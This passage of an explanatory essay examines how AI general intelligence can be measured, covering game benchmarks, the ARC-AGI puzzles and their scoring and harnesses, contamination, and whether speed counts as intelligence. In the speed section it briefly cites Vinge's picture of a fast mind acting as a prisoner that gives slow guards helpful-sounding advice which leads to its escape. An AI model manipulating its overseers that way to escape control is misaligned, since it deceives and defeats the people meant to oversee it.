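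NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, which summarises a paper by Togelius and colleagues, makes a similar criticism of language models' successes at well-known games. Many of these successes depend on software written for the particular game, and performance drops sharply without it. Togelius and colleagues propose that a general player should learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. They consider this far beyond current systems, partly because language models have no good way to build up knowledge over long periods of play.

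### Learning an obscure board game

A test by Epoch AI gives some support to that view and some reason to doubt it. Earthborne Rangers is a little-known board game, played mostly with cards, in which the player explores a wilderness. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models play the opening part ten times, with up to 21 objectives each time. The first eight attempts are practice, and the score is the better of the last two. Models receive the rulebook and can look up cards and keep notes, but they have to discover the objectives for themselves.

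At first, practice made almost no difference. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that models' scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 attempts. The models seldom tried different sets of cards, although the choice of cards could double a player's maximum score. They also managed fatigue poorly, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, and random play lost 3.5.

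Newer models did learn. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten attempts than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. This is direct evidence that models can build up useful knowledge through notes, at least in a game they can play as text. Epoch AI also reports that leading models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best person. Only 13 people completed the human trial, and they came from the researchers' networks, so they may not be typical.

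GPT-6 Astra's score jumped in its first results because it had worked out how to use one card to avoid much of the difficulty of fatigue and travel. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted the benchmark to measure more than whether a model can find "one weird trick". But the best human player had used the same card, and finding a powerful strategy that earlier models had missed is a sign of learning. The ban is therefore easier to justify as a way to measure other skills than as a reason to discount Astra's discovery. Epoch AI still plans to test new models both with and without the card.

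### New rules and changing rules

The computer scientist Vinay Chaudhri has proposed a test in which familiarity with a game would help much less. He named it the Gardner test after Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games for Scientific American. According to Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*, the system is given the rules in plain English only when the game begins, and must then play without human help. One of Gardner's variants is tic-tac-toe in which the first player to get three in a row loses. A system that had only memorised good play in the ordinary game would try to get three in a row, which loses this version.

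The system also fails if it breaks a rule even once. Chaudhri thinks this matters for uses such as finance and military rules of engagement, where a small mistake could be disastrous. But it is a severe standard for general intelligence. A player that made a legal move 99.9% of the time would complete a 40-move game without a violation 96% of the time, but 100 such games only about 2% of the time. People sometimes make illegal moves too, especially in games they have just learned.

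A system might also pass without general intelligence. An engineer could use a language model to translate the English rules into code and then run an ordinary search program on the result. Such a system would handle many strategy games, but it might be useless for a task that has no stated rules.

*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) proposes changing a game's rules during play, with no warning, no earlier data and no simulator. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can assign reliable probabilities. In a card game, for example, low cards might start to beat high ones. A program that translated the rules only once, at the start, would keep playing by the old ones. To adapt, a player would have to notice the change, work out what it was, and stop relying on habits that suited the old rules.

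### Whose games, and which abilities?

Games that people enjoy favour human priors, the knowledge and assumptions people bring to a new task, such as the expectation that keys open doors. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid this bias by including every computable environment. Ying and colleagues reply that most of those environments are games nobody would build or want to play, and that their own aim is to measure human-like intelligence. Using games people enjoy makes sense if AGI means matching people, but it would be a poor way to compare people with an intelligence that had developed in a very different world.

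Ying and colleagues' selection is also much narrower than the range of games people enjoy. It consists of popular casual games that someone can learn in two minutes, with little room for long stories or strategies that take hours. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to add longer and more complex games.

Contamination is hard to prevent. Ying and colleagues keep 90 of the 100 games private. They also wrote new code for every game, so a model that knows the original has not seen the exact levels or controls. Two students invented new variants of 30 games, which could replace games that become too familiar. Ying and colleagues concede that no benchmark can rule out that a model benefits from having seen similar games. A company could use the same method to produce thousands of casual games and train a model on them. A high score might then show skill at casual games in general, which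 is broader than skill at chess but still much narrower than AGI.

Even a wide set of games leaves out some abilities. Schaul and colleagues answer the objection that game-playing agents lack bodies by suggesting games in realistic three-dimensional worlds, where an agent must interpret what it sees and control its movements. Such games would test navigation and some physical reasoning, but not whether a robot can pick up a wet cup without dropping it. They also argue that a game tests abilities such as intuition and creativity whenever those abilities help a player win. Many social skills are useful mainly for dealing with other people, so a game can test them only if it includes people or convincing substitutes.

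## What do the ARC-AGI puzzles measure?

The ARC-AGI puzzles measure how well a person or machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence. Their creator, François Chollet, wanted a test that a system could not pass just by having more built-in knowledge or more practice than a person. The first two versions use coloured grids, and the third uses small games without instructions. Leading models did badly on each version at first but have since scored over 90% on all three, although on the third they needed software that preserves their reasoning between moves. The foundation that runs the tests does not consider these scores proof of AGI. Outsiders can't tell how much the models practised on similar puzzles.

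### How developers can buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying a huge amount of practice. OpenAI's program Five, for example, beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of it. But Five could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

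Chollet also imagines a program that stores every situation it has encountered, along with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With enough stored situations, this program could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling a situation unlike any it has stored.

People can't be given skill so easily. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a more general ability to learn it.

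### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

A system's intelligence is the average of these scores over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks that matter most to the examiner. Priors are the share of the solution the system has before learning. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution it can't get from its starting knowledge or from the simplest rule that fits its training examples. Chollet measures all three using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something.

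Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task, but the second starts with much more of the solution built in.

| | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Second system | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

An ordinary benchmark would rate them equal. By Chollet's measure, the first is four times as intelligent on this task.

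Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is that positive numbers are true. If the next point, −0.1, is also true, that rule fails, while a longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would be right. Chollet concludes that a system that always picks the simplest rule will fail when the future differs from the past. His example depends on the label he chose, since the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong if −0.1 had been false. Still, it shows that finding a short description of the evidence, which SuperARC rewards, does not always prepare a system for something new.

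Like Legg and Hutter's measure, this score depends on algorithmic complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Chollet also conceded that measuring everything a system already knows is generally impractical. He therefore recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, and wrote that a system with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not take it. Language models trained on much of the web have far more extensive priors than the ARC puzzles assume, so most of the famous scores come from systems that should not have taken the test under his original rules.

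*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions the definition itself. It accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people mean by the word.

### Solving a grid puzzle

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his definition. It had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them private. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids (3.3 on average) and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid and must get every cell right. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours.

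The table shows a much simpler puzzle of the same kind. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is an empty cell.

| | First example | Second example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, top row | 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 |
| Input, middle row | 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Input, bottom row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| Output, top row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | ? |
| Output, middle row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | ? |
| Output, bottom row | 0 2 0 | 3 0 0 | ? |

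In the first example, the coloured cell might have moved down two rows, the whole grid might have turned upside down, or the cell might have fallen to the bottom. The second example rules out the first two explanations, because moving down two rows would have taken the cell off the grid, and turning the grid upside down would have left the cell in the middle row.

Unlike either example, the test has a second coloured cell in the way. Someone who thinks of the cells as solid objects will expect the 4 to fall until it lands on the 1, so the left column reads 0, 4, 1 from top to bottom.

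Chollet allows certain priors, including the assumption that objects are solid. He took his list from the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology, according to which people are born with basic expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The puzzles avoid language and pictures of real things so that a person's education gives little advantage. Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled exactly which expectations are innate.

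### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. Solving a puzzle might require several steps in order, or treating a shape as a symbol for something else. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

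In 2019 Chollet criticised his own format for giving only right-or-wrong marks and little chance to test ideas. He suggested letting solvers ask for more examples and scoring them by how much feedback they needed. The games apply a similar idea. They also resemble the hidden-rule version of the prediction test, because a player has to discover how each game works before planning ahead.

AI GameStore copies games that people already enjoy, but ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to avoid anything familiar. Their games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys, and green does not mean "go". To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also aimed to reject any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

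Twenty-five games are public. The other 110 are private and deliberately harder, with mostly different mechanics. The foundation uses 55 of them to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who were also playing for the first time. The foundation tested ten members of the public on each game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle values.

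The score for a completed level is

min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where h is the human baseline and a is the player's number of actions, as *VISTA* (2026) gives the official rule. A player that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The square penalises players that try everything until something works. The 115% limit stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. Levels that the player doesn't finish score zero.

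Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Here is an example in which a model fails to finish the last level.

| Level | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0% | 5 |

The weighted total is 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1 = 5.5 out of 15, so the model scores 36.7% for the game. The score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10 out of 15. A model that earned 115% on all four finished levels would get 66.7% instead of 76.7%. The final result is the average over all the games.

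The scoring counts only actions taken in the game. Restarting a level counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), but a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Finishing a level that late would earn at most 4%, though a model that stops early also can't attempt the later levels.

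The foundation changed the scoring rules soon after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original version, which used the second-best of the ten players as the baseline and capped each level's score at 100%. The new version uses the median player as the baseline. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player took 15, a model that took 20 would have scored 25% under the old rules and would score 56% under the new ones. Claude Opus 4.6's launch score rose from 0.25% to 0.50% in the revised results.

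### Scores since 2020

The table shows how scores have risen on each version. All the ARC-AGI-3 results are from the private games used to test commercial models, run with the foundation's standard harness.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Leading competition result | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
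| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | by July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

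The competition results are not directly comparable with the rest, because entries must run within strict limits on computing power, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes. The scores for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, which says the model matched the previous best on the two older versions. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also scored above 90% on both.

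The foundation thinks the test's early history shows that it detects something important. Language models improved at almost everything between 2019 and 2024 as developers trained them on more data, but they still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose sharply only when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. That kind of reasoning later proved valuable for programming and other work. This supports the claim that the score measured progress, but it is only one episode, and the foundation interpreting it this way also runs the test.

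### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard one discards the model's hidden reasoning after every move, so the model sees only what it chose to write in its visible notes. For example, a model that takes 20 moves to work out that purple squares open doors may have to work it out again if it doesn't write it down.

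The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses two features that OpenAI designed for its models. One keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The other, compaction, shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep using earlier work. The table shows Astra's score at each reasoning setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
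| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made little difference with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter than it did with the standard harness at the maximum reasoning setting. With the standard harness, it did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason in private reasons more in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

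On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same setting, the runs with the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. Astra probably spent much of its effort under the standard harness recovering what it had already worked out.

OpenAI raised this problem before releasing Astra, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which argued for using both features with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting 38.3% with the official 7.8%. That would be a nearly fivefold rise, but OpenAI's title describes a threefold one, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

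In response, Chollet rules out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as testers report them along with the cost. The Provider Adapter meets that standard. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* agrees that any developer can use the adapter's features but objects that OpenAI sells a model, while an assembled system earned the 99.9%.

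The foundation had good reason to distrust specialised harnesses. It hired researchers to build general ones around three public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three the foundation says the researchers started with, so the example shows that a harness may transfer to one new game and fail completely on another. The foundation went further and concluded that hand-built strategies do not transfer to unfamiliar games.

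The foundation also cites the success with the Duke harness as evidence that models can perceive the games well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) disagrees, arguing that scores depend on perception rather than planning. A language model may have to read 4,096 numbers where a person sees a picture. If perception is the main obstacle, a system could score low even though it would plan well if it could see the board properly.

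Every score depends on the harness as well as the model. With the standard harness, the score partly reflects how well the model takes notes, because the model relies on them for memory. This harness is a fair way to compare models under identical conditions, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human test, because people could remember their reasoning between moves. It is also closer to how customers can use the model.

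Models should be compared under the same conditions. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

### Can trial and error solve the puzzles?

*OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI* (2025) argues that the grid format allows large-scale trial and error. A solver can test any rule on the example pairs before it answers. With 100 basic operations, such as "rotate" or "fill the largest shape", a program can form a million three-step rules, try them all and keep one that fits. Most plans in ordinary life don't come with examples to test them on, so success by this method might not carry over to them.

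Some programs do earn points this way. The winner of the 2020 competition tried combinations of hand-written operations. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a search program without neural networks that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. But blind search quickly becomes impractical, because the same 100 operations can form a trillion six-step rules. Results this low don't show that trial and error alone could explain scores above 90%.

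A narrow neural network has done much better on the first version. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a model trained only on ARC data solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. Training and testing took little more than four hours on one graphics processor. If the company's result holds up, a model that can't converse, write code or play chess can reach a score that would have looked like a breakthrough in general reasoning a few years ago. The same model solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, so the harder version gives some protection against high scores from narrow systems.

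ARC-AGI-3 penalises trial and error in the game, where every wrong move counts, but not in simulation. With a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own programs for parsing the board, modelling the game and searching for plans. In a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. A program can use a model of the game to try a million plans without making a move. This is a legitimate way to plan, and people also imagine moves before making them. But it works only after the player has discovered the rules, so the action count mainly measures how much exploration a player needs in the game.

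### Practice on similar puzzles

A company can train a model on millions of similar puzzles even when the test puzzles are private. It can have a model write and solve new grid puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two versions, on purpose or by accident.

Its evidence includes reasoning written by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave the model grids of numbers without saying that they came from ARC or which colour each number stood for. The model still wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the standard ARC colour code. Its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material, although this doesn't show that the data included the private puzzles.

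The Decoder notes that the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public before Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, but his test can't show what Anthropic trained it on.

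Outside the ARC-AGI benchmark, Astra set records in mathematics. But TNW reports that at launch it scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a broad index from the company Artificial Analysis, despite scoring eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3. Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tasks the next day, so this comparison is weak evidence that Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 was narrow.

Training on similar games would make the action count a poor measure of intelligence under Chollet's definition. His formula divides by both priors and experience, but the action count covers only experience within the game. A system that had practised on a million similar games could need very few actions and still be an inefficient learner overall. As in the Frostbite comparison, human players also bring years of experience, so the count is incomplete for them too.

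*PotARCin* (2026) also questions whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has learned the rule well enough to use it in closely related problems. In the falling-cell puzzle, a model might produce the right grid but fail to say which starting grids could have led to it, which a person who understood the rule could do.

### How people compare

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it accepted a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. Many games had six or more successes, but where only two people succeeded, a person chosen at random has about a 20% chance of completing the game. Alberto's claim that people reliably score above 90% is therefore doubtful.

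The human baseline also includes only people who finished the level. On the later levels, which carry the most weight, these may be the better players, which makes Astra's result more impressive. With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, the foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even if machines solved the games.

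Action counts leave out how much a run costs. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) shows that cost differences can be much larger elsewhere in the series, with more than thousandfold differences in efficiency between systems with similar accuracy. Chollet's 2019 definition leaves out money and computing power, but he suggested that researchers could add them.

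### The claims in 2019 and now

In 2019 Chollet thought that if a machine could solve ARC puzzles as well as a person, people could teach it a wide range of tasks with a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally require human-level reasoning about new problems. He also thought its abilities would cover nearly the same range as human thinking. But he called these claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the hope that chess would lead to general intelligence. He acknowledged that nobody had yet tested whether ARC scores predict performance on anything else.

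Today's leading models can learn many tasks from a few examples, so the first expectation has partly come true for them. But that doesn't necessarily follow from a high score. Cognizant's small model did well on the original test, scoring 76%, though below the best scores, without acquiring a wide range of human abilities.

The foundation's recent claims are more modest. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra succeeded, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra's games had fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation points out that the real world often has neither.

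The foundation says it designs new versions to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Because the designers look for such tasks, a low score on a new version shows that they have found a weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are. A machine could score near zero on one version and still match people at most other things.

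The foundation is now considering how to test AI for open-ended innovation and self-improvement. For those tests, it may have to abandon the rule that tasks should be easy for people. Few people have made a major discovery or built a better AI system, so a machine that failed such a test would not necessarily be less generally intelligent than an ordinary person.

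## Does answering faster count as being more intelligent?

Answering faster doesn't by itself make a system more intelligent, because a system can solve easy problems very quickly and never solve a hard one. Tests still have to take time into account, because with unlimited time a program could solve many problems by trying every possibility, which takes little intelligence. A machine's speed also depends on its hardware and on how much its owner spends, so its accuracy under several limits on time and cost is more informative than a single measurement of its speed.

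### Speed tests and power tests

Psychologists distinguish speed tests from power tests. A speed test has easy items and little time, for example crossing out every letter "a" on a page in one minute. Nearly everybody could finish eventually, so the score measures how quickly they work. A power test has hard items and ample time, so the score measures which problems a person can solve at all. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, note that psychologists usually classify intelligence tests as power tests, also called "potential tests". But typical IQ tests have a time limit, so speed still affects the result.

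People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, including tests of speed. But the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats processing speed and reaction speed as separate abilities from reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this theory the best-supported model of human cognition.

Psychologists have also argued over how strongly intelligence correlates with inspection time, or how quickly a person can perceive a small difference, such as which of two lines is longer. Even a correlation of 0.5 would account for only a quarter of the variation in intelligence scores, so plenty of slow people would still reason better than many quick ones.

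We may also learn little about machines from a correlation found in people. People's brains work in broadly similar ways, so a difference in speed may be a clue to some other difference between them. But a program moved to a faster computer produces the same answers sooner.

Suppose a test has 40 easy items and 20 hard ones. System A answers one item a second but can solve only the easy ones. System B takes a minute per item and can solve them all. The table shows how many items each system would get right under different time limits.

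| Time limit | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 10 |
| 40 minutes | 40 | 40 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 60 |

A wins 40 to 10 if the test lasts ten minutes, but B wins 60 to 40 if it lasts two hours, so the examiner can decide the winner by choosing the time limit. The choice of items matters just as much. If all the items were easy, B could at best draw, and if they were all hard, A would score zero however long it had.

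### A dog's mind at high speed

System A would still get 40 items right if a faster computer let it answer a million a second. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a similar point in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any ..." he asked. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. Vinge evidently expected the answer to be no, but he added that a cleverly rewired dog's mind might be different. On this view, running a mind faster lets it do more of what it can already do, but giving it a new ability requires changing the mind itself.

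Vinge called a mind that merely thinks faster than a person "weakly superhuman", but he thought it could still be dangerous. He compared it to a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly, which would give the prisoner years to find advice that sounded helpful but led to escape. Strong superhumanity would require more than speeding up a mind equal to a person's.

He also mentioned the opposite possibility, which he considered far-fetched, that engineers might run a mind equal to a person's very slowly on weak hardware. Such a mind might take a month to answer a question a person could answer in a minute. It would do badly on any test with a human time limit, but it would have abilities that the dog's mind lacked at any speed.

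The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do what a person does, but faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains that the outside world would seem very slow to such a system. Because the definition also requires human-level ability, a pocket calculator doesn't qualify, however fast it is. Measuring a system's speed can therefore show that it is a speed superintelligence only if other evidence has established that it can do what people do.

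One objection to the dog example is that extra time can sometimes make up for a lack of ability. With unlimited time and enough paper, a person could carry out any computer program by hand, even one far more intelligent than the person, and reach the same answers. This suggests that the two differ only in speed. But the person could follow every step without understanding any of it, and somebody would have to supply the program, whereas the dog's mind has no such program to follow.

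Search is a more practical example of time replacing ability, but looking slightly further ahead takes much more time. Even with ideal pruning, each extra ply of look-ahead in chess takes about six times as much work, so a program that ran a million times faster would search only about eight plies deeper. That could make it a much stronger player, but it could still only play chess.

A more basic objection to scoring speed is that processing speed has no clear meaning for an AI model. Unlike a person's reaction time, a model's response time depends on the chips it runs on and how many users share them. Chen points out that a person's time over 100 metres, like a model's response time, would be a simple and exact score, but nobody would accept it as a measure of intelligence.

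### Making do with limited time

The best case for taking time into account comes from definitions that make scarcity part of intelligence. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", and time is one of those resources. A doctor who has five minutes with an emergency patient can't order every test and must decide which question to ask first. With a whole day and an unlimited budget, the doctor could order every test and would need less judgment, so the choices made under the time limit are more revealing.

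Raw speed doesn't count as intelligence under Wang's definition, however. An endgame tablebase can produce a perfect chess move almost instantly, but it isn't intelligent in Wang's sense because it already has complete knowledge of every position it covers and never adapts. A system may also do better on a faster computer because time is less scarce, without having become any better at using limited time.

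Wang's later wording, given in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals under the same shortages. The paper emphasises that people learn most of their solutions, so they may solve the same problem differently as they gain experience. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when we call an animal or a human expert intelligent. This matters for a speed test because a system could manage its time sensibly and still get most answers wrong.

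Researchers disagree about whether a definition of general intelligence should include limits on resources. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, describes general intelligence as adaptation to open environments using limited resources. Legg and Hutter left efficiency out of their definition, although they considered it important. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that leaving efficiency out makes intelligent machines seem easier to build than they are, because an exhaustive search that would take longer than the age of the universe could then count as intelligent.

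Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that a dull system might never solve many hard problems, even with infinite time. But they doubt that speed and intelligence are independent. In their example, a system that quickly finds a reasonable action and improves it when it has more time seems more adaptable than one that produces nothing useful for an hour. A single finishing time doesn't measure how a system's answers change with time.

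### A test that starts at a microsecond

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to include time in a general test of intelligence. They started from Legg and Hutter's idea of averaging an agent's rewards over many environments. In their version, rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random averages zero.

Adding up all the rewards an agent earns in a fixed time would favour agents that act quickly but choose poorly. Suppose one agent acts 1,000 times a second and earns an average of 0.01 per action, barely better than chance. Another acts once a second and earns 0.9. The fast agent collects 10 points a second and the slow one 0.9, although the slow one makes much better choices. Averaging the reward per action solves this, since the scores become 0.01 and 0.9.

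But an agent could exploit the average by acting at random until it got lucky and then stopping. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count only the first

n × t / τ

actions, rounded down, where n is the number of actions the agent took, t is the time of its last action, and τ is the time allowed. Suppose an agent has 60 seconds and takes six actions in the first 30, with rewards of −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. It then stops, with an average of one third. The rule counts only the first 6 × 30/60 = 3 actions, so its score is −1/3. If it had kept acting until the end, all its actions would have counted.

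They also wanted a test that would suit both very fast and very slow systems and give an estimate whenever the examiner stopped it, which they call an anytime test. It begins with one of the simplest environments and allows one microsecond. Each new round lasts 50% longer than the previous one. The next environment is more complex if the agent earns a positive reward and simpler if it earns a negative one. No environment appears twice, so the agent can't memorise the right actions. The final score is the average reward over all the rounds.

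A system that needs a second for each action cannot act in the first 35 rounds, so it scores zero in each of them. Suppose it then earns 0.8 in every round, while a system that can act within a microsecond earns 0.3 in every round from the start. After 50 rounds, or about 21 minutes, the fast system leads with an average of 0.30 to 0.24. After 60 rounds, or about 20 hours, the slow one leads by 0.33 to 0.30. The ranking can therefore depend on when the examiner stops the test, although in a real test the rewards would not stay constant, because the environments would get harder for a successful agent.

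Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that speed is crucial when their test is short and matters less when it is long. They also define versions of the test that ignore time. The test is an ingenious way to avoid choosing a single time limit for people, animals and computers, but it doesn't settle how much weight speed should get, because whoever decides when to stop the test sets that weight.

### Speed in "A Definition of AGI"

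Hendrycks, Song and colleagues give speed a fixed share. They define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult across a range of mental abilities, and speed contributes 10% of their total score. It consists of ten parts worth 1% each:

- searching text or images for a target
- comparing items to find differences
- reading
- writing
- simple arithmetic
- reacting to a single signal
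- choosing the right response to one of several signals
- noticing small differences
- judging which of two things is, for example, larger
- moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse

A system earns each 1% for speed if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. Time spent on unnecessary reasoning counts against it. There is no bonus for being faster than that adult, so extra speed can't make up for poor reasoning or memory. System A could earn at most 10% of the total from speed, however fast its hardware.

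GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 3% for speed, earned on reading, writing and arithmetic, although GPT-5 was a far more capable model. Both scored zero on the other tasks, but for different reasons, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-4 lacked the abilities that many of them required, such as processing sound, while GPT-5 had such abilities but was slow.

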